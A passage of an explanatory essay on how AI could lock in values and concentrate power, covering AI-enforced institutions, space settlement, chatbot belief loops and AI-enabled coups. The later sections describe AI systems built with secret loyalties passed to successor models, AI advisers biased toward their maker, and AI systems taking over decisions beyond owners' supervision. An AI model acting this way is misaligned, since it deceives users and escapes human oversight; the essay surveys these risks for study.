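Majority votes would protect against random drift. If one of a hundred copies of the AI developed an odd view of elections, the other ninety-nine would outvote it.

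These methods could be cruel if the systems were conscious. Constantly resetting a human mind would be seriously wrong, and AI systems might also have interests that matter morally. Finnveden and colleagues leave this question open, partly because unscrupulous people could use such methods even if doing so were wrong.

### When concepts change

Consulting an unchanged copy of an AI works only if the copy can understand the case. Suppose a religious state requires everyone to rest from sunset on the seventh day. Thousands of years later, some of its citizens settle a planet where one side always faces its star, so the sun never sets. The state starts up its original AI judge and asks what the rule requires there.

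The judge may approve if she hears that the settlers keep a weekly day of rest by the clock, but she may decide they have broken the law if she hears that they no longer wait for sunset. Both descriptions are accurate. She couldn't decide the case without learning about other planets, and whoever taught her could influence her answer.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest three signs of drift. A well-informed judge might plainly contradict what the original judge said. The original judge might hear a fair summary of the new judge's views and be confident that the new judge had broken a rule she never wanted broken. Or the ruling might depend on something that should be irrelevant, such as the order in which the judge heard the arguments.

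The sunset case would probably show the last of these signs, so the state would know that something was wrong, but not which ruling was correct. The founders may never have decided whether they cared about the sunset or the rest, in which case there is no correct answer to preserve.

In reply to Finnveden and colleagues, the computer engineer Wei Dai described a failure that would be harder to detect. He imagined a civilisation that has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. It fills space with whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure. One of its AI systems finds an argument for a design that seems twice as efficient. The argument is wrong, but the other AI systems accept it because they all share the same flaw in reasoning. They adopt the new design and stop producing what the founders wanted, although nobody has changed the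 stated goal. A vote among the systems would not catch the error, since the flaw affects all of them.

Finnveden broadly agreed. A civilisation that wanted to keep thinking about its values could repeat its reasoning under different conditions and have many reviewers check it, but he accepted that the reliability of this process would remain an open question. His best guess was that a competent and open-minded civilisation would probably get things right, at least where there was a right answer.

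A more cautious institution could refuse to consider difficult questions. It could choose an acceptable option whenever a case was unclear, and forbid research in philosophy. This could preserve even an incoherent set of values, since nobody would be allowed to discover the incoherence. Dai doubted that anyone could reliably filter out dangerous reasoning, and pointed out that new technology often raises philosophical questions, such as how to use it safely. The institution might therefore have to stop technological progress too, which could leave it unable to escape the end of the Earth.

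### A single point of failure

An institution with complicated values could let every AI system interpret them, or it could give the task to a central group of judges and build all the other systems to follow their rulings. Finnveden and colleagues tend to favour the central approach. The institution could put far more resources into each interpretation, and it is easier to check whether a system obeys a ruling than whether it shares a whole set of values. Central rulings would also keep distant parts of the institution from slowly developing different values and coming into conflict.

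The drawback is that a mistake at the centre would spread everywhere. If the judges misread the clause on elections, loyal officials worldwide would enforce the misreading, and the more loyal they were, the less likely anyone would be to stop it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having several groups of judges who settle their disagreements before anyone acts on a ruling.

This would help if the groups made different mistakes. Copies of one mind would share its blind spots. Groups with different designs would be less likely to fail together, but they might also interpret the founders' values differently, and the institution would need some way to choose between their interpretations.

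### Agents that act at random

A perfectly stable AI ruler might still escape lock-in if it sometimes chose its actions at random. Over a long enough time, an unlucky choice could lead to an outcome its founders never intended.

According to a standard argument, a rational agent never needs to choose at random. If one option is worth 10 and another is worth 6, flipping a coin between them is worth 8 on average, which is less than choosing the better one. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, accepts this calculation but points out that an agent with limited memory can provably do better if it has access to a randomising device, even if it is ideal in every other way. Any real institution would have limited memory, however many computers it owned.

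Zollman (2020) is more doubtful, concluding in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* that it is hard to make sense of choosing at random without accepting some difficult consequences. So it isn't settled how often a well-designed AI ruler would choose at random.

An AI that often chose its actions at random could still have stable goals. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level, uses randomness to decide which moves to explore, but its goal is always to win. An AI government could likewise choose at random between two equally good sites for a school without putting elections at risk. Randomness threatens an institution only if some of the random choices could damage it. If the chance of this were one in a billion each year, the institution would last a billion years on average. That risk would prevent most institutions from lasting a trillion years but would hardly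 affect one meant to last a million.

### Reflection and convergence

Careful reflection might lead different institutions to the same values. This could happen if there are moral facts for them to discover, as moral realism holds. It could also happen through evidential cooperation in large worlds. On this view, an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents in distant parts of the universe will choose, which gives them all a reason to act on a compromise between their values.

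Finnveden and colleagues concede that their claim would be false for philosophically ambitious institutions if all such institutions converged. A liberal federation and a religious empire could then begin with opposed constitutions and end up behaving in almost the same way. Only institutions that refused to investigate certain questions could keep their different values, and Finnveden and colleagues hope that few would refuse.

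This objection makes lock-in less important for open-minded founders but not for dogmatic ones. A ruler who feared that reflection would change his successors' minds would have a reason to forbid it. Moral discoveries also might not change behaviour, because a ruler could learn what was right and not care.

### Disasters, rivals and aliens

The last step assumes an institution that already has unchallenged military and economic power, and does not cover how it gained that power. Such an institution could keep copies of its AI systems, its data and the equipment to rebuild in many places, so only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could end it.

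Finnveden and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. At a constant rate, that would mean one every million years on average. An institution that ran on AI should last longer than this. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly because their dust could block sunlight and kill crops. AI systems could run on nuclear power until the dust settled, and no disease could infect them.

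Complex life on Earth will probably die out in one to two billion years as the Sun changes, so an institution that lasted longer would have to leave Earth. If it settled only a few nearby star systems, its settlements could exchange messages within years. More distant settlements could not consult one another, but each could carry the same values and fixed rules for resolving differences if they met again.

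Rebels would also have little chance. Loyal AI systems could do all the work the institution depended on, so a strike could not bring it down, and they could greatly outnumber everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues think the institution might only have to keep others from obtaining extremely destructive weapons and from leaving to found a rival civilisation. It might not need to control what people believed, and it could still let them change its policies by voting. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because an attack that would do limited damage in a decentralised world might cripple one with a single authority.

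Alien civilisations are the main exception, because they might be more powerful than the institution when it first met them. The outcome would depend on whether territory in space is easier to defend than to conquer. According to the best models that Finnveden and colleagues know of, first contact is probably billions of years away. After about 150 billion years, the expansion of space would put each cluster of galaxies out of reach of the others, so an institution that controlled its own cluster by then would never meet outsiders again.

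### AGI-enforced constitutions

An institution like this could serve two rival countries instead of a dictator. The countries might want a permanent peace but fail to agree on one because each suspects the other would break the agreement once it was strong enough. Human judges might take sides, and a later government might ignore them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the countries could jointly design AI systems to represent their compromise and give those systems enough military power to enforce it.

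This would solve the problem only if both countries could inspect the systems and be sure that neither had secretly built them to favour its own side. They would also have to trust their work on alignment completely, since they would be arming systems that neither could overrule.

The enforcers could guarantee only free elections and let voters decide everything else. They would still have to judge what counts as a free election, and their judgement about the voter with a thousand copies could decide who wins.

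Finnveden and colleagues think that getting rival groups to agree would be much harder than paying for permanent stability. A society with AGI could be extremely rich, and stability would look more affordable if everyone could live in luxury anyway.

### How confident the argument is

Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about some steps and time scales than others:

| Step or time scale | Their view |
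|---|---|
| Storing values | The argument seems solid |
| Building aligned AI | Less certain, but people could probably solve the easier version with enough time and investment |
| Preventing drift | More likely than not, an institution could remove practically all the internal drift it wanted to |
| Withstanding disasters and rivals, once dominant | The argument seems solid, except against aliens |
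| Millions of years | Especially confident, because a society could stay on Earth and stop changing |
| Billions of years | Harder, because it would have to leave Earth and might meet aliens or unexpected physical events |
| Trillions of years | More likely than not, leaving aliens aside |

They admit that they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They are more confident in a weaker claim, that such stability has at least a 20% chance of being feasible for trillions of years. Since the argument can't be more certain than its weakest step, better storage or stronger defences would make it little more certain. Evidence that AI systems can learn for a long time without changing their goals would help most.

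In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill lists AGI-enforced institutions among the events that are fairly likely to happen within our lifetimes and to have extremely lasting effects. This claim goes beyond feasibility, and the argument in the table isn't enough to support it, because someone would also have to want such an institution, become powerful enough to create it, and solve alignment first.

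Dai questioned whether feasibility is the right thing to ask about, since almost anything might be feasible if people sacrificed enough for it. If locking in a set of values required giving up 99% of what the future could be worth, he thought that loss would matter more than whether it could be done. It would probably discourage founders who wanted a flourishing civilisation, but might not discourage a ruler who mainly wanted to stay in power.

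## How values could become fixed without a single ruler

An AI-run institution can preserve its founders' values only if they have the power to set it up. Values could also become fixed in a world that nobody rules, if succession, generational change, changes of mind, inventions and broken treaties stopped disrupting them. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes technologies that could weaken each of these causes of change without requiring a dictator.

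### Death, upbringing and changes of mind

Leaders with very long lives would not have to hand power to successors. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely. He would never have needed an heir, and copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army.

A whole electorate could also stop dying. If births then added 1% to the population each year, the people alive at the start would remain a majority for about 70 years. If births added only 0.1%, they would remain a majority for almost 700 years. But living longer doesn't stop people from changing their minds, and it gives them more time to do so.

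Designing the values of new beings would remove generational change. After AGI, most new beings will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents might eventually be able to do the same for their children. If 90% of each generation keeps its parents' religion and nobody else converts to it, about 12% of the founders' descendants will still follow it after 20 generations. If design raised that rate to 99.9% per generation, about 98% would still follow it after the same period.

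Even if families and companies each made this choice separately, together they would entrench the moral views of their time. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill worries that moral progress may work the same way. If parents in 1700 could have designed their children's values, many would have passed on the belief that slavery was acceptable.

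Self-modification could stop people from changing their minds. Today, people can influence their own beliefs only clumsily, for example by choosing different friends. A digital person could edit the code that contains her beliefs, and neuroscience might one day let biological people do something similar. A religious zealot could make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence would change his mind. A party member could prove his loyalty by making it permanent, and his colleagues might then feel they had to do the same.

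A zealot who used technology to change his own values would still be able to change them back, but he would never do so if he had also given himself the desire to stay as he was. Nobody knows how many people would modify themselves this way. It would matter most if they also held power for a very long time, since self-modification without long life fixes a person's values only until death.

### Inventions and treaties

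People whose values never change can still lose power when somebody invents a new weapon. At technological maturity this would stop happening, because there would be almost nothing left to invent. Disruption would slow well before then, as fewer discoveries remained. MacAskill adds that better forecasting would help leaders avoid mistakes, and that advanced societies could manage floods, droughts and disease.

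Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that when technology changes quickly, no set of practices stays advantageous for long enough to take over. If technology stopped changing, competition would have time to favour whatever worked best. Societies that did anything else might slowly lose ground until the world settled into an arrangement that nobody had chosen.

Countries could agree to limit this competition, but one that grows much stronger can demand new terms. A treaty could prevent this, as an AGI-enforced constitution could, if both countries built their military and police systems to obey it. The treaty could still have an expiry date or allow changes that both sides approved.

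MacAskill thinks both sides might want a treaty like this, because war and economic conflict waste resources they could have shared. Assadi lists commitment problems and private information as obstacles to agreement between rational parties. AI enforcement that both sides could verify would deal with the commitment problems. It wouldn't reveal private information, such as whether the other side had a hidden factory, although Assadi suggests that advanced lie detection, if possible, might help states coordinate.

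### Territory that nobody can conquer

Even without a treaty, borders could last if conquest became too difficult. Under defence-dominance, holding territory is much easier than conquering it, so a weak state can keep its land against a strong one. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. At technological maturity, there might be no new methods of attack left to find, so if defenders had the advantage then, they could keep it indefinitely.

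Star systems are the most important case, because they contain nearly all the resources that civilisation could ever use. On Earth, large holdings tend to break up as owners die, heirs quarrel and armies invade. An immortal owner of a star system that nobody could conquer would not lose it in any of these ways. She might sell it or give it away, but MacAskill argues that the final distribution of star systems would still depend heavily on who owned them first.

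Settlers might be able to make the first claims very quickly. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimate what it would take to send self-copying machines to every galaxy humanity can still reach. Their plan starts with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and launch solar collectors into orbit around the Sun, and the collectors send back energy for more mining. Because each round of mining supplies the energy for a larger one, the machines would dismantle all of Mercury in about 31 years.

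By then the collectors surround the Sun, and a third of the energy they capture is available to launch probes. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself from the material it finds, along with fuel for slowing down. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a replicator could weigh 30 grams. They also consider one of 500 tonnes, based on a conservative design from 1980. The last two columns show how long the collectors would need to power all the launches:

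| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Time with 30-gram replicators | Time with 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six-hour figure therefore depends on making the replicator about 17 million times lighter than the 1980 design. Even 11,400 years is very short compared with the life of a galaxy, but long enough for rivals to catch up.

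Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. At 99% of light speed, a tiny grain can destroy a probe, and the number of probes needed for one to arrive grows exponentially with the density of dust. They calculate that reaching one of the most distant galaxies would take 30.7 probes, which they round up to 40. With ten times as much dust, it would take 30.7¹⁰, or about 700 trillion. But the argument about lasting ownership doesn't require other galaxies, because the Milky Way alone has about 250 billion stars, and settlers could reach them at much lower speeds.

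### Who would get the stars

*Persistent Path-Dependence* considers three ways to allocate star systems: "finders keepers", an auction, and some principled procedure. States could also negotiate. Suppose that country A has the best launch technology, B is the richest, and C has the most people. With invented figures, the shares might look like this:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finders keepers | 80% | 20% | 0% |
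| Auction | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Equal shares per person | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Negotiation once A is ahead | 66% | 24% | 10% |

A finders-keepers rule turns a short technological lead into permanent ownership, and an auction does the same for a lead in wealth. An auction also raises money, so C could gain more than its 20% if the sellers divided the proceeds by population.

The negotiated shares assume that a violent race would destroy 30% of the value of the stars, leaving A with 56% of the original value, B with 14% and C with nothing. By negotiating, they save that 30% and split it equally. C still gets only 10%, because it could take nothing by force. If the three had negotiated before anyone knew who would lead, C could have asked for much more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly says that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before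 an intelligence explosion.

Principled procedures can also go wrong. For example, giving each person an equal share would reward whichever country could create the most people before the count, and digital people might take very few resources to create.

Under a finders-keepers rule, a faster rival might overtake whoever launches first. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a probe at half the speed of light takes two billion years to reach a galaxy a billion light years away. A rival probe at 99% of light speed could leave more than 900 million years later and still get there first. For a star ten light years away, the rival would have to leave within about ten years. So a brief head start would secure nearby stars much more reliably than distant galaxies.

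Countries might join the race even if they didn't want the territory. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group could send "police probes" across the universe to stop dissidents from settling out of its reach. A civilisation might also claim galaxies only to prevent others from using them against it.

### Whether settlers could hold what they claimed

Invaders must launch far more mass than they deliver, because they need fuel to slow down. In Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion design, slowing a 30-gram machine from 80% of light speed takes a probe of almost 14 tonnes, about 450,000 times the machine's weight. Defenders can build weapons on the spot and power them with a whole star.

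Defence-dominance in space requires more than making invasion difficult, because an attacker who only wants to destroy a settlement doesn't have to slow down on arrival. One kilogram at 99% of light speed carries as much energy as about 130 million tonnes of TNT. If someone fired it from ten light years away, the defenders would see the launch only about five weeks before impact. They might survive by spreading out, but an attacker who could destroy most of what they had built could also threaten to do so unless they surrendered.

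It would also have to begin early enough. A 30-gram replicator that has just landed can't defend anything, so a second group arriving soon afterwards might take the system from the first. And if settlers gradually abandoned the values of the people who sent them, even permanent borders wouldn't preserve those values.

### Selection among settlers

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) argues that the settlers who move outwards fastest will come to dominate the frontier of space settlement, whatever the first settlers wanted. The argument assumes that settlers have varied or changeable values, that each colony can choose its own strategy, and that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed star systems.

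In his model, a colony grows at a star for a while and then sends out "seeds" to found new colonies. If each seed travels a distance *x*, and the time from founding one colony to founding the next is *T*, the frontier moves at *x*/*T*. Suppose seeds travel 100 light years at half the speed of light, which takes 200 years. Colonists who stay 100 years at each star advance 100 light years every 300 years. Colonists who stay 1,000 years, perhaps because they want to enjoy living there, take 1,200 years to advance the same distance. After 12,000 years the first group has travelled 4,000 light years and the second only 1,000.

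Competition pushes the speed of expansion as high as settlers can sustain. At the very front, each colony launches many seeds, but on average only one survives to found another colony. Settlers who spend resources on anything other than expansion fall behind.

Armstrong and Sandberg reply that Hanson's process needs many generations. In their plan, probes fly directly to distant galaxies, and their replicators could then claim nearly every star within two or three generations. That leaves little time for selection to change anyone's values. In the example above, a direct flight of 4,000 light years would take 8,000 years, so it would also arrive before the fast colonists.

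However, stopping lets each colony replace the seeds lost on the way. *Space races*, which builds on the long-range model, concedes that the model is not optimised for speed and that competition within a civilisation might lead settlers to choose other strategies. The dispute therefore depends partly on how many probes survive long flights, which is what Armstrong and Sandberg are least certain about.

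Hanson (2008) argued that the character of our descendants in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. If states agreed on property rights before anyone left, and could enforce them on the frontier, settlers would have no reason to race.

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition shapes and that almost nobody would have chosen. He gives the spread of farming as a historical example. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but they could support more people on the same land, so they usually won when the two groups fought over it. In a more extreme case, which he takes from Bostrom, digital minds might stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them compete.

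Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong defensive advantage could each prevent an evolutionary future, in which competition decides the outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that a world government has a 40% chance of forming. If it doesn't form, strong coordination has a 40% chance, and if neither happens, a strong defensive advantage has a 50% chance. The probability that none of the three exists is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 18%. Someone who accepts these numbers and thinks competition would inevitably decide the future without any of the three should give an evolutionary future at least an 18% chance.

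If defenders had an advantage over attackers, settlers who had fallen behind could keep their stars and use them as they liked, but the race for empty systems would continue. Peaceful societies might survive for billions of years in the small region they had claimed, while the fastest settlers took almost everything else.

### AI systems and their users' beliefs

Beliefs might converge through the ordinary use of chatbots. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that language models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them to users, and then learn the strengthened beliefs from those users. The researchers think this loop could eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs.

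In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes noisy measurements and also listens to the AI, which knows only what people tell it. People treat its answer as independent evidence, so they count their own earlier opinions twice. If the AI gives each person's reports a weight of λ₁, and people give the AI's reports a weight of λ₂, everyone becomes locked in to a false estimate when

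(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which the weight of old evidence changes each time it passes from the users to the AI and back. At 1.1, the weight grows about 117-fold over 50 rounds, while new measurements add only a fixed amount each round, so the old evidence increasingly outweighs them. At 0.9, the old evidence loses almost all its weight. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each value. The group's estimate approached the truth at 0.9 but settled on a false value every time at 1.1.

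With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold, but this result depends on the AI adding up its users' evidence. If the AI instead gave each user a weight of 0.01, λ₂ would have to exceed 1, meaning people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person tends to fall as a group grows, and that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data could work against lock-in.

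They then simulated the loop in words. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and an expert who summarised those opinions and repeated them to the group. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On one topic, opinions started in two opposing camps, with an average near 0.5, and moved to about 0.9 over 200 rounds.

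This is weak evidence about people, because the same model played everyone and nobody received new facts. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that groups of language models talking only to one another produced text that converged in meaning across 73 conditions, even though their vocabulary kept growing. So the simulated people might have converged because they were language models, whether or not they trusted the expert.

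The best evidence in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's GPT models through a website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues arranged the concepts in these conversations into a tree and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be, on a scale from 0 (all identical) to 1 (all unrelated). They focused on concepts about morality, politics or religion.

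Messages to GPT-4 became less diverse over time, while messages to GPT-3.5 became more diverse. The trend turned downwards at all three model updates the study could test, which fits the idea that newly trained models narrow what people talk about. Among the most active 1% of users, with controls for who was writing, all six measures pointed to less diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The study leaves the cause of the drop unexplained and calls for randomised experiments.

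*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compared a larger version of WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. It found that individual users' habits change little, that very active users differ greatly from others, and that results from WildChat may not apply to the average user. It did not test the lock-in hypothesis, but its findings are a reason not to generalise from the most active 1% of users. Because individual habits change little, it is also more plausible that some changes in overall diversity come from a changing mix of users.

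Qiu and colleagues accept that even a clear fall in diversity would be much less than lock-in. A company can retrain a chatbot within months, and its users can switch to another, learn new facts or lose interest. A year of data also can't show how long an effect will last. If a loss of diversity halved every ten years, 93% of it would remain after one year, but only about a millionth after two centuries.

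A loss of diversity in people's views would last for ages only if it survived new AI models, new evidence and new generations. Chatbots alone are unlikely to make it last that long. But people could turn a temporary loss into a lasting one if they began designing their children's values, or making their own beliefs permanent, while opinion was unusually narrow.

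## How AI could concentrate power

People can settle permanently on one set of values and still share power widely. But AI could also take power away from most people, because rulers and owners would need fewer people to work for them or cooperate with their plans.

### Why the powerful need other people

The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by Rose Hadshar. Anyone running an organization that large has to pay people, train them and give them reasons to stay. If its purpose is abhorrent, some will warn others or refuse to take part.

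Suppose a president wants to stay in office illegally and needs 1,000 officials and officers to help. If each has a 1% chance of exposing the plan, and one exposure would stop it, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If obedient AI systems replace 990 of them, only ten people could expose the plan, and the chance that none of them does rises to about 90%. Real coups can survive some refusals, so the difference would be less extreme. The AI systems might also refuse. If their developers had trained them never to follow illegal orders, they could be a stronger check than officials who fear for their careers.

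States depend on their citizens for taxes, work and military service. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments working in people's interests. A government that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. According to the paper, investment in education and the rule of law under autocracy in South Korea and Taiwan helped bring about democracy two generations later.

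Businesses need people both as workers and as customers. Workers' pay has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI replaced most workers, they would receive much less money unless governments redistributed it, and strikes and boycotts would lose most of their force.

Hadshar told 80,000 Hours in an interview that she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme power concentration if AI never improved beyond its current level. She is worried about AI that can do nearly all human work. Today almost everyone has labour to sell, which others can't easily take from them. A billionaire who wants 10,000 more engineers has to find them, persuade them to join and get them to work well together. With such AI and enough computing power, he could instead run 10,000 copies of one AI engineer.

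This wouldn't concentrate power if everyone had equally good AI, since everyone could get more done. But Hadshar expects access to be unequal, because rich people can buy more computing power and some developers will have much better systems than others.

### Seizing power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three factors that could help a small group seize power:

- Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
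- Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people use and trust.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far more capable than anyone else's.

A head of state is in the best position to demand personal loyalty, since he already commands the army and the civil service. The danger of secret loyalties comes more from people inside an AI company. If a company's AI systems help to build their successors, those systems could pass a hidden loyalty on to each new generation, and governments might rely on systems that obey somebody else. Exclusive access to advanced AI would help any of these people plan better than their opponents.

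Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but this record may be a poor guide to the danger from AI because it comes from a time when every coup needed human soldiers and officials. 80,000 Hours adds that even without better technology, a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading other forces not to intervene. Armies may be cautious about giving AI control of weapons, but a government that feared falling behind a rival might rush.

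People planning a coup would also have to trust their AI. If AI systems often pursued goals of their own, they might turn on the plotters. Progress in making AI do what its users want would remove this deterrent. Developers could train the systems to follow the law even when a user orders them to break it, and independent auditors could check them for secret loyalties. Closer government oversight would make it harder for a company's leaders to seize power, but it could make it easier for government officials.

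### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could also become dominant without attacking anyone, if its economy grew faster than others for long enough. Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is now about a twenty-fifth, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*. A difference in growth rates of roughly 0.7 percentage points a year is enough to explain the change.

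AI could make such differences much larger. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. Suppose that a leading bloc of countries produces 60% of the world's output and grows by 50% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 20%. The ratio of the bloc's output to everyone else's starts at 1.5 and rises by a quarter each year, because 1.5/1.2 = 1.25. After *n* years it is 1.5 × 1.25ⁿ, unless the others learn to copy the bloc's technology and start growing at the same rate:

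| Years | Bloc's share if nobody copies | If others match its growth after 5 years | If others match its growth after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 82% | 82% | 70% |
| 10 | 93% | 82% | 70% |
| 20 | 99% | 82% | 70% |

Copying is often easier than inventing, so the rest of the world might grow faster than the bloc. If the rest of the world grew by 60% a year from the third year on, the bloc's share would fall back to 60% about seven years later. Japan and China gained on the United States in roughly this way in the twentieth century, though catching up gets harder once there is little left to copy.

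Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains why growth rates might differ so much. After AGI, a country could spend its output on making more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. Its growth rate would then rise with the size of its economy. In the simplest version of this model, two economies with outputs of 60 and 40 might start out growing at 6% and 4% a year. The larger would have 86% of their combined output after 15 years and 98% eighteen months later. Output in this model soon becomes infinite, so the model can describe only a limited period.

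The model treats each country as if it were alone. But the United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output, so if all other countries traded as one bloc, they would outgrow it. The argument therefore holds only for a country with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks a country that leads in AI could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. An eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would give the United States about 73% of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

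No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade could be very expensive. Forethought considers a case where output falls by two-thirds everywhere. That would be a disaster at today's growth rates, but an economy that doubled every year would recover in less than two years. A leader might also separate from its trading partners gradually, or threaten to do so to get better terms.

Forethought takes copying more seriously as an objection. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An AI system built in California might teach workers in Germany to make advanced robots, and Germany would then have those robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made its own companies richer. It might do so if a small group had seized power, or if a bloc of democracies extended today's export controls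 on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that copying the leading country's technology would become much harder once AI systems did all the sensitive research, because there would be no human employees to leak it or spy on it. He thought even a small country could then outgrow the world if it had a large enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. His argument is more convincing for software than for robots, which buyers can take apart. If AI software stopped improving quickly while factories still took years to build, other countries could use those years to catch up.

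A single company would find it easier to control what it sold, but it would start much smaller. In Forethought's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, then has nine months before rivals catch up. To overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion, the company would have to double its capital every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Forethought originally estimated that doubling would take about a year after AGI, which would leave the company with only about $1.7 trillion. Forethought later noted that faster doubling is more plausible if AI software has already improved enormously by then.

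### Interfering with what people know

People might not resist extreme power concentration if they don't notice it happening, even though nearly everyone would lose from it, including most people who are powerful now. In her profile, Hadshar uses the term "epistemic interference" for the erosion of people's ability to understand events and coordinate. She considers it the least studied of the main routes to concentrated power, and doubts that it would be enough without the others.

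In a scenario from the profile, an AI company called Apex wants to merge with a rival. The president proposes blocking the merger, but a powerful government council relies on AI that Apex built, whose economic models predict a collapse if he does. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers hear persuasive arguments that the merger is good for the country. The proposal is soon forgotten, and the only systems that could detect the bias in these predictions and arguments belong to the people who benefit from it.

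Some interference could happen without a plan. Events might move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. A company might also unintentionally train its advisers to favour its interests. Secrecy would make both problems worse, even if the company had good reasons for it, such as keeping dangerous information from criminals.

Hadshar says it isn't yet clear how powerful AI persuasion will be. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This shows that talking to an AI can change what people do. Hiding who controls a country would be much harder, because it would mean misleading journalists, judges and rival companies for years, and they would have AI too.

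Competition between AI companies should reduce some kinds of bias. If one company's AI adviser concealed the company's misconduct, a rival's adviser could reveal it. This protection is weaker when the companies want the same thing, such as lighter regulation. AI could also improve public understanding. In the European Center for Populism Studies interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson argues that AI could make democracies more responsive and help societies coordinate.

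### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose power without anyone trying to take it. Suppose one bank has a person approve every loan, while its rival lets AI decide and so can charge less. The first bank has to do the same or lose customers. Kulveit and colleagues think competition like this could remove people from decisions in companies, governments and culture, even if AI improves slowly and no AI system plans a takeover.

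Changes in one area could speed up changes in another. Companies that save money by using AI can spend some of it lobbying against limits on AI, and weaker limits help them make more money. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care what voters think. In culture, ideologies that destroyed their own followers have tended to die out, because only people could spread them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology however much harm it did.

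Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people might be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of wealth and almost no influence over what the economy produces. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses might outbid people for land and energy until many could no longer afford necessities.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a related argument by comparing AI to oil. Some governments that live off natural resources neglect their citizens because they don't need their taxes. Once AI does most of the work, states and companies would similarly have little reason to invest in ordinary people. The comparison also gives some grounds for hope, since Norway was already a democracy when it discovered large oil fields in 1969 and has remained one. Drago and Laine don't think the curse is inevitable either, and they argue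 for technology that keeps people economically useful and for stronger democratic institutions.

Kulveit and colleagues think that much of the power held by the owners of AI could pass to the AI systems themselves, because the systems would make decisions too quickly, and on too large a scale, for their owners to supervise. This would not be power concentration in the usual sense, since no small group of people would be in control.

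| Route | Does anyone have to intend it? | Who could end up with power |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing power | Yes | Leaders of a government, an army or an AI company |
| Outgrowing the world | Probably, since someone has to stop others from copying | A country, a bloc or a company |
| Epistemic interference | Not always | Whoever controls the leading AI systems |
| The intelligence curse | No | States and companies that own AI |
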